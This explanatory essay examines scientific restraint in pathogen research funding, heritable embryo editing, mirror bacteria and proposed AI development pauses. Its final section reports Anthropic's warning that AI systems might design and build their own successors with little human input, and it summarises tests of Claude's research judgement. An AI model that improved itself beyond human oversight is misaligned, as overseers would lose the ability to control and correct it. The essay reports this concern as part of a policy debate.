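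For researchers who do apply, enforcement relies mainly on their own declarations. They must state in writing whether their work might be dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A false answer can cost a laboratory its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for more. If lying gains a laboratory one year's funding and being caught loses it five, lying gains more than it loses on average when the chance of being caught is below 20 percent. With a quarter of the answers audited, the auditors would have to recognise at least 80 percent of the false ones they check to remove this incentive, which would be difficult when experts disagree about the definition of dangerous work.

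American funding once gave the government influence over research abroad as well. In January 2013, laboratories that relied on this funding could not restart their work, including some in other countries. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" and requires a check on safety standards elsewhere. The ban stops American taxpayers from paying for dangerous work in those countries, but also gives up the chance to attach conditions to it. A laboratory that loses its grant can continue the work with money from its own government.

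The policy also does not cover research done entirely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone seeks federal money to make the agent. Making a virus from a design usually involves ordering synthetic DNA, and suppliers could serve as a checkpoint because they can refuse a dangerous order whoever is paying. From July 2027, NIH will require the researchers it funds to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, but this requirement also depends on federal funding.

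## Heritable human genome editing

Gene editing changes chosen letters in the DNA of living cells. By 2015 leading scientists in the field agreed that nobody should yet use it to make a baby, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced that he had done so. The flu pauses had stopped work at a fairly small group of specialised laboratories. Editing an embryo takes cheap, widely sold materials and the help of a fertility clinic, so this restraint depended on far more people, any one of whom could break it.

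### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Doctors already treat patients with gene editing. In 2023 the FDA approved a treatment for sickle cell anaemia that edits the cells that make blood. Doctors can edit these cells outside the body and test a sample before returning the rest. The cells are somatic, meaning their DNA does not pass to the patient's children, so a mistake would affect only the patient, who can consent to the risk.

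An edit made in a fertilised egg also reaches the future child's own eggs or sperm, because every cell in the child's body comes from that egg. A person with one edited copy of a gene has a one in two chance of passing it to each child. If everyone has two children, the number of carriers stays the same on average from one generation to the next. A harmful edit could therefore persist indefinitely unless it stopped carriers from having children.

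The standard editing tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. It combines a protein that cuts DNA with a guide molecule that matches the target sequence. Sometimes it cuts a similar sequence elsewhere, which causes an off-target change. The intended cut can also go wrong, because it severs both strands of the DNA and the cell has to rejoin them. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos that had one faulty copy of a gene needed for sight, to see whether they would repair it by copying the healthy version. Zimmer (2026) reports that the repair failed in about half of the embryos and that some lost the entire chromosome.

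An edit may also reach only some of an embryo's cells, which makes the embryo a mosaic. Clinics can't easily rule this out, because testing a cell destroys it. If a fifth of an embryo's cells are unedited and a clinic tests five at random, all five will be edited about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the clinic will wrongly conclude that the edit reached every cell. Real tests may reveal even less, because clinics usually take cells that would form the placenta rather than the baby.

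### The condition set in 2015

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organising committee, which included Paul Berg. Both had organised Asilomar, the obvious model for scientists setting their own limits. The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. It called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety and effectiveness issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* noted that the organisers did not call for a ban or a moratorium.

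It is hard to declare either part of this condition met. Researchers can find many faults by studying animals and donated embryos, but the bioethicist Ana Iltis told Zimmer that some harms might not appear until after birth. Somebody therefore has to decide when incomplete evidence is good enough for a first attempt. There is also no agreed measure of social consensus. The committee did not specify how many people had to agree, or whether agreement in Britain would count if Germans objected. It also wanted a separate consensus for each proposed use.

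Each part of the condition also makes the other harder to meet. People can't judge whether a use is acceptable without knowing its risks, but funders have little reason to pay for studies of those risks while the public objects. People who think embryo editing is wrong in principle can also withhold agreement however good the safety data become. That may be a proper role for the public, but it makes this condition much harder to meet than the one in the Berg letter, which biologists could meet by improving containment. The committee asked the academies to create a permanent international forum, though it accepted that each nation would make its own rules.

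### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. His team injected CRISPR into eggs along with the sperm, aiming to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana. He announced the births on 25 November 2018, as scientists were gathering in Hong Kong for a second summit.

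The medical case was weak. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that experts immediately pointed out that clinics could already prevent a father from passing HIV to his child. At most, editing could offer the girls some protection later in life, and even that was doubtful, because the data He Jiankui presented indicated that neither twin had the exact deletion that makes some people resistant to HIV. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* criticises how he obtained consent. The parents received treatment, care and allowances worth $40,000, and nobody explained the technical terms or the alternatives to them.

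Many people around the world knew about the experiment beforehand. *Making sense of it all*, a study of the ethics of the case, describes this "circle of trust", whose members knew different amounts and reacted differently, but none of whom told the public. It argues that earlier disclosure could have prevented the pregnancies. Stanford University reviewed its academics' contacts with He Jiankui and said in 2019 that the academics had raised serious concerns and had taken no part in the work. Most members of the circle did not belong to his organisation, so they had no shared employer to report him to, and the 2015 summit had not set up a body to receive such reports.

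The need to publish had discouraged biologists from breaking the pause on recombinant DNA research, but He Jiankui seems to have expected acclaim for announcing his work, much like the payoff in the prisoner's dilemma for racing while others hold back. Publication is also a poor safeguard against the birth of a gene-edited child, because the child already exists by the time the researcher publishes.

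So many people could do this work that one of them was likely to misjudge the response. Suppose 1,000 groups can edit an embryo and start a pregnancy, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one goes ahead that year is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even though almost every group respects the norm.

Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment. *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) quotes a statement by 122 Chinese scientists who called the experiment a major blow to the reputation of Chinese life sciences. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. The charge was "illegal medical practices", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. Chinese guidelines already forbade using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but the criminal code did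 not mention the practice. China later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

He Jiankui is now free. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he continues gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government. The court case confirmed that a third edited child had been born. He told the New York Times in January 2026 that all three children were healthy, but Zimmer notes that nobody has independently assessed them.

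### A moratorium or a pathway

In March 2019, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues) called for a formal moratorium by governments. The 18 scientists and ethicists who wrote it came from seven countries and included Berg and three other members of the 2015 committee. They wanted each country to pledge voluntarily not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, and thought five years "might be appropriate" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project, *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). After that period, a country could permit a particular use if it consulted openly, the medical case was compelling and its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

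The director of the NIH backed the proposal, but Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR who had also served on the 2015 committee, did not sign it. According to Stammzellen NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019), Doudna preferred that the academies develop international standards. He Jiankui had already ignored a clear norm, so restating it more forcefully might not deter the next person. But Lander and colleagues were appealing to governments, which, unlike scientists, can back a pledge with prison sentences. A bigger weakness was that the pledges were voluntary, so a researcher could move to a country that had not made one.

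In September 2020 an international commission convened by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society defined a pathway to clinical use. It recommended that nobody attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make the intended change without causing others. It would limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child who was genetically their own. This separated the two parts of the 2015 condition, since scientists could test the technical part against written criteria while each country debated whether to allow the practice at all.

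Despite the pathway, the organisers of a third summit, held in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", partly because countries still lacked adequate rules for it.

| Proposal | Release condition | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | Safety, effectiveness and broad social consensus | Not specified, though each nation makes its own rules |
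| 2019 call | A fixed period, perhaps five years, followed by conditions for each use | Each country |
| 2020 commission | Reliable and precise editing, at first only for couples without a good alternative | An international panel would assess the science and each country would decide |
| 2025 call | Ten years | Not specified |

### Start-ups and the ten-year moratorium

In 2025, three organisations that represent makers and researchers of gene and cell therapies called for a 10-year moratorium on heritable editing. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they argued that heritable editing was unsafe, that no compelling medical need justified it and that the world had not agreed on its ethics. They wanted stronger legal bans, no academic or financial rewards for people who broke them, and limits on access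 to equipment and materials. Limiting access would be difficult because researchers use the same materials for ordinary laboratory work.

Many of the alliance's members have a commercial interest in the claim that nobody needs embryo editing. The treatments they develop for patients might compete with it, and could lose public trust after another scandal. But the claim has good support, since most couples at risk can have their embryos screened instead.

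It is also unclear when the ten years would end. According to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), the same organisations said in November 2025 that heritable editing must remain off limits until there was safety evidence covering several generations, including data from primates. Macaques take about four years to mature, so following edited monkeys until they have grandchildren would take most of a decade even if the work began immediately. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt again asked for "at least the next 10 years" in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), and if each new call restarts the ten years, the moratorium has no fixed end.

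The November statement was a response to companies that hoped to make embryo editing a business. Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, had announced one that summer called Manhattan Project, and told NPR (2025) that ending genetic disease was as significant a mission as that of the original Manhattan Project. Undark (2026) reports that the company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 because of what Tie described as "co-founder conflict". Tie then started Origin Genomics, which was testing its technology on cells in September, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

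Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, has raised $30 million. The Independent cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company considered running tests in the United Arab Emirates, where the law is more permissive. Business Standard reports that Preventive promises to publish its findings and to avoid clinical trials until it has shown that the technology is safe. The safety requirement is a kind of release condition, but the company has a financial interest in deciding that the requirement has been met.

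The technology is improving. Base editing, a newer method, changes single letters of DNA while nicking only one strand. In a study published in *Nature* in September 2026, Egli's group used base editing to alter two genes in embryos and found none of the extensive damage it had seen with CRISPR, though some embryos were mosaics. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains that early embryos repair single-strand damage well but double-strand breaks much less reliably.

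Štěpán Jeřábek, the study's first author, said the goal was to understand DNA repair and that important safety questions remained. But another author, Nathan Treff, works for Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos and will help pay for the next stage of the research. Treff told Zimmer that the study brought doctors closer to repairing embryos that patients would otherwise discard.

### What holds people back now

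More countries now have criminal penalties. Japan's guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no penalties, according to Kyodo News' *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos* (2025). In July 2026 the Japanese parliament made implanting them a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Basic research remains legal, but Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting. Officials can then order changes or stop the project.

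The American restriction is less secure. Since the end of 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the FDA from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A company cannot lawfully run such a trial without the agency's permission, even with private money. But the restriction lapses if Congress fails to renew it. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment might lead to a change.

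A separate federal policy bars government funding for research on human embryos but does little to stop private projects. The *Nature* study relied on Czech foundation money, and a company with a commercial interest is helping to fund Egli's work. The policy may slow research, but it also prevents the government from attaching conditions to grants, which it was able to do for recombinant DNA research.

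Professional disapproval matters most to people who need university posts, journals or medical licences. It matters less to a founder with private investors, although the founder still needs embryologists and doctors. It also didn't stop He Jiankui, even though he had a university post to lose.

Weak medical demand probably does more than disapproval to keep people from editing embryos. If one parent has a single copy of a gene variant that causes disease, about half of the couple's embryos will be unaffected. With five embryos, the chance that all carry the variant is one in 32. Couples whose embryos would all be affected are rare. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov, who favours screening, told Zimmer that clinics had safely used ordinary fertility treatment 15 million times since 1978.

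Parents who want taller or cleverer children could be a larger market, but hundreds or thousands of genes influence many such traits, and Egli thinks scientists might manage only three to five edits in one embryo. A company could still sell edits that lower the risk of a common disease, such as changes to PCSK9, which affects cholesterol and is one of the two genes Egli's group altered.

Nobody has publicly reported the birth of another edited child since He Jiankui's three. This is only modest evidence that the restraint is working, because an edited child may look like any other, and no international body inspects fertility clinics. Law probably restrains the new companies more than it restrained him, since they have named founders and investors who could lose money. But if editing becomes reliable, a company could open a clinic in a country that permits it and treat customers who travel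 there.

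## Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium would be a microbe built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody ever do so, although they thought the ability was at least ten years away. Their appeal came much earlier in the life of the technology than the 2015 summit on editing embryos, which set its conditions when many laboratories already had the tools.

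### Molecules with a left and a right hand

Many molecules come in two forms that, like a pair of hands, are mirror images and can't be turned to match. The molecule that gives spearmint its smell has a mirror image that smells of caraway, because the receptors in the nose are also handed and the two forms fit them differently. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each of their main building blocks, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of these molecules at once, so a mirror organism would have to come from a laboratory.

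On its own, given nutrients it could use, a mirror bacterium would live much like an ordinary one. The concern is how it would interact with other organisms. Immune systems recognise and attack bacteria largely through molecules that fit together, and many of them would not fit their mirror-image targets. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the subject from October 2026, argues that even a strain without toxins would be extremely dangerous, because a body that can't clear it would provide warmth and plentiful nutrients. Animals and plants might be just as vulnerable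 as people.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill many bacteria, but ordinary phages could not infect mirror bacteria. Many of the predators that eat bacteria, and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce, might also fail against them. Much of the food around mirror bacteria would have the wrong handedness, which would be a serious handicap. But some nutrients have no handedness, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that experts think there would be enough of these for mirror bacteria to grow in people, animals and plants.

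According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), only a few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but protecting every species at risk would probably be impossible. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

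### The warning of December 2024

A few years earlier, mirror bacteria had seemed an exciting project. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that George Church, the geneticist who later signed the warning, and Ed Regis had suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life would be safe because it would not interact with other organisms. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to find bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria as a strong contender, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

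Several teams then took early steps towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told The New York Times (2024) that making one would have meant creating "a second tree of life". Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who studies the risks of biotechnology, became worried as the work started to look feasible, and took his concerns to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

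The group that eventually published the warning in *Science* included Adamala, Church, Esvelt, specialists in immunology and ecology, and two Nobel laureates. Some of them had had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. The 299-page *Technical report on mirror bacteria* gave the argument in detail.

Adamala and colleagues recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They would reconsider if "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 could resume once they had better containment. Adamala and colleagues explicitly rejected that condition for mirror bacteria, because laboratories have accidents, bacteria can evolve past built-in safeguards, and once a weakened strain existed, somebody else could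 make a version without the safeguards.

The release condition doesn't specify who would judge the evidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could collect enough. Experts convened by the British government in January 2025 concluded that "we won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being" (quoted in MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*). Tests with mirror molecules might show that one part of the human immune system copes better than expected, but not that a whole mirror bacterium would be harmless to wheat, bees and people. In practice the condition is close to a permanent ban that nobody has to renew.

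### Meetings, statements and a funding ban

The authors and a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, worked with institutions in several countries to discuss the warning. More than 150 experts attended a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, according to Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning*. The article described institutions' positions at the time as mixed. A technical workshop followed in Manchester that September.

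MacKenzie and colleagues list the official responses. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. In February 2026 a Chinese arms-control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a briefing in March.

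All of this was advice, but the American funding ban of July 2026 went further and also covers mirror organisms. A six-word footnote says that making an agent more harmful "includes creation of mirror organisms". It does not mention mirror genes or proteins, so reviewers would have to decide whether a project that makes some of a mirror organism's parts counts as potentially dangerous.

Governments are still learning about mirror life. In November 2026 the Rand Corporation published a guide for officials who might first hear of the idea in a briefing. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) explains what mirror life is and describes the policy discussion as still emerging.

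The number of endorsements overstates the amount of independent evidence. WHO's account of the risks follows the *Science* paper closely, sometimes almost word for word, and MacKenzie and colleagues also base their account of the danger largely on it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) are an exception. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, they applied a framework they had already developed for gain-of-function research and concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing, but that the potential risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

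### Where permitted research should end

Almost nobody wants to ban mirror molecules. The body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs. They also can't reproduce. People disagree about the work between making a single molecule and making a living cell.

| Work | Position |
|---|---|
| Individual mirror molecules for drugs and research | Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions, and WHO says these are "not a focus of concern" |
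| Artificial cells of ordinary handedness | Adamala and colleagues think most of this work should continue |
| Studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules | Adamala and colleagues suggest international programmes, carried out openly |
| A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins | Disputed; WHO says some scientists regard it as a red line |
| A complete set of mirror genes or proteins for a cell | Adamala and colleagues want to prevent it |
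| A mirror bacterium | Adamala and colleagues, and many others, say nobody should create it |

A mirror ribosome is contentious because it could be useful for making mirror proteins for medicine but is also an important part of a mirror cell. In September 2025 the biochemist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* against stopping research in the field. According to *Mirror Life* (2025), the article appeared the same week as the Manchester workshop, as scientists prepared to debate the red lines.

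Stopping research earlier prevents more useful work but leaves more time to react if someone breaks the rule. Suppose that five hard steps separate current chemistry from a mirror cell, and that each takes three years. A rule-breaker would still need nine years to finish if other scientists stop before the third step, but only three if they stop before the fifth. Adamala and colleagues favour keeping several difficult and expensive steps between permitted research and a mirror cell, with regular reviews because new discoveries could remove some of those steps.

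Existing rules are poorly suited to mirror bacteria because many apply only to listed organisms or DNA sequences, and no list of known germs includes a mirror bacterium. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues for judging artificial cells by their properties and intended use. This would cover a mirror cell whatever species it copied, but a reviewer would still need to know how many mirror-image parts make a project dangerous. Participants at the British meeting suggested case-by-case decisions on work that approaches a self-replicating mirror cell, while NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that scientists and security experts define the boundaries in advance.

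### Objections to the warning

The warning may overstate the danger. The experiments on immune responses used isolated molecules, and a whole bacterium might provoke a response in some other way. Michael Kay, one of the 38, conceded in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

However, restraint can be justified even if the worst scenario is unlikely. If the harm would be 10,000 times as large as the benefit, creating mirror bacteria is worthwhile only if the chance of that harm is below one in 10,000, and nobody has evidence that it is that low. The warning about mirror bacteria also carries some weight because several of the people who gave it were giving up something they had hoped to make, whereas the flu researchers who vouched for their experiments in 2013 wanted to resume them.

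Some researchers stress what the world might lose by giving up mirror bacteria. At a symposium of the Biophysical Society of Japan, speakers described new drugs, mirror antibodies that the body would not break down, and mirror silk. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that one speaker presented estimates of the economic impact and argued that creating mirror life would greatly speed up the research. Bacteria are good at manufacturing molecules, so the advantage is real. But WHO expects that improved chemical methods could make enough mirror molecules for medicine. If that is right, giving up the bacteria means giving up a cheaper way to make things that chemists can make anyway. If chemical methods stay expensive, the loss will be larger.

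The public warning may also have given a malicious reader the idea of using mirror bacteria to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can withdraw the warning once the technology becomes easier. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the *Science* paper, argues that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". The history supports this. Scientists were already proposing the work for public funding in 2019, and a private warning would have missed some of them, just as Szilard's campaign missed the Berkeley physicists in 1940. Nobody can use the idea quickly, so governments have time to prepare. Publicity was probably the better choice, but its risk will grow as the technical obstacles shrink.

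### Why restraint has been cheap so far

A reader commenting on *Biological risk from the mirror world* writes that somebody has a strong reason to continue with fossil fuels, AI and nuclear weapons, but that "there is no strong argument for building mirror life". No company sells a product that depends on mirror life. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, had commercial promise within a few years of its pause, and support for banning the research then faded.

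Rivals also have little to fear from coming second. A country whose enemy has nuclear weapons may want its own as a deterrent, but having mirror bacteria would not protect a country from another's. Adamala and colleagues say that researchers can study defences and detection without making a mirror bacterium. Mirror bacteria are close to the case in Grace's toy model of a race where the danger is so high that nobody should build, whatever the rival does. A government that accepts the warning has little reason to race, though one that doubts it might still see an opportunity.

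Creating mirror bacteria would also be difficult. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Few laboratories could attempt a project of that size, far fewer than can edit an embryo. But the cost would not stop a determined government or a large company, and the dates are guesses. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years. In it, the chemist Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, says that the time needed depends on how many steps turn out to be hard. The Biologist's estimate, also 10 to 30 years, is based on current trajectories, so AI that speeds up biological research could bring the date forward.

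### Detecting a mirror cell

Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 even without the warning, so the absence of one is not yet evidence that the restraint works. So far, scientists have given up only a distant ambition. Restraint will be harder when a laboratory can make most of the parts, perhaps for a profitable drug, and the remaining steps look manageable. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning and has called for laws against creating mirror life, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes this in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* and adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect.

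Verification is also weak. The British experts noted that current disease surveillance would miss mirror bacteria because it detects only natural handedness. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a test that uses glowing dyes. A dye attached to DNA can emit light that twists in a direction set by the DNA's twist, so a mirror cell should produce the opposite signal. Researchers could check the method safely on an unusual left-handed form of DNA that occurs in ordinary cells. Suitable cameras and microscopes have been shown to work in the laboratory, but the complete test is still a proposal.

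Such a test would detect a mirror cell only after somebody had made it. To detect a project earlier, Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA, which could be a bottleneck while few suppliers sell them. A laboratory able to make its own would avoid this monitoring. The British experts also acknowledged that "bad actors" could ignore an international agreement. As of October 2026, MacKenzie and colleagues still described international legislation on mirror life as something for the future.

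## Proposals for a coordinated pause in AI development

Almost nobody loses money by giving up mirror bacteria, but companies already earn billions of dollars from the AI systems that some people want them to stop improving. Even so, calls for a pause spread between 2023 and 2026 from outside campaigners to the heads of the leading companies. By mid-September 2026 the company heads had endorsed slowing down but had not agreed on how to do it.

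### The letter of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. The organisation explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

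The limit would have been hard to apply. The letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 and the FAQs to "larger" ones, but nobody can measure a model's capability before training it, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size.

No leading company paused. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, companies kept speeding up development and invested vast sums in infrastructure. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Even full compliance might have changed little. OpenAI took more than two years to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so a company could have spent a six-month pause collecting data and chips for its next model. Khrushchev had similarly complained that a country could spend Eisenhower's one-year suspension of nuclear tests preparing for its next tests.

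Another early proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, tied pauses to test results instead of a fixed period. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop the related work and tell the others, who would also stop until they had adequate precautions. In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

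### The statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute no longer proposed a fixed period in its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do so safely and keep control of it, and until there was "strong public buy-in". They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

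The condition, like the one scientists set for embryo editing in 2015, does not specify how much public support is enough. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the institute's own poll, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the existing, largely unregulated approach. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but someone who wants more regulation may still want the United States to build it before China does.

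The scope of the prohibition is also unclear. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, which thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all" of them. A company's AI could meet the first definition years before the second, and the company might not know until after training.

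The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not "even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The difference is small in practice, because work would stop until somebody decided the measures were adequate.

### Anthropic's post and the replies to it

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post of 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors with little human input, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Much of their evidence came from inside the company. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that this eightfold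 increase almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude's help.

For an AI system to improve itself, it has to decide what to try as well as write code quickly. Anthropic tested Claude's ability to make such decisions by finding 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asking Claude for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time in April, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could therefore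 often correct a mistake, but did not yet have better judgement than the people it worked with.

Anthropic asked only for the option of a global pause, as ControlAI pointed out in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, though many headlines said that it wanted one. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. They thought that a company pausing alone would do little more than change who was in the lead. They also wrote that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they did not propose any.

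The day before, OpenAI had instead set out a plan for federal regulation in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). MLex (2026) quotes its view that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented OpenAI's plan as a rival approach.

Both companies wanted the ability to slow down, but OpenAI put more weight on governments deciding when to use it. On 8 June, in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. Altman then proposed a forum led by the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries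 would have a reason to join, because those that followed the forum's rules would get access to the technology.

Some critics doubted that there was any reason to slow down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's coding figures showed a helpful tool and not "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) noted that American unemployment was still only 4.3 percent despite predictions that AI would eliminate jobs.

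Employment figures are weak evidence about whether AI can do AI research, and Giansiracusa's objection has become harder to defend. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Both results involve much more than faster typing, though neither amounts to AI improving itself without people.

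Giansiracusa also doubted that Anthropic was sincere. The company had confidentially filed to go public days before the post, and a warning that its products were extraordinarily powerful might attract investors. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't affect whether the evidence is right.

Gordon Goldstein, a writer on technology and security, accepted the warning but argued that a pause would be unenforceable without control over the whole chip supply chain. His essay, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, was published by the Council on Foreign Relations but gives only his own views. He also pointed out that Favaro and Clark never mentioned China. They had cited a nuclear treaty as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but conceded that such arrangements took decades to build and that there would not be that much time with AI.

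### What developers have held back

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, arguing that intense competition makes it hard for any company or country to do so alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), an Axios article, compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

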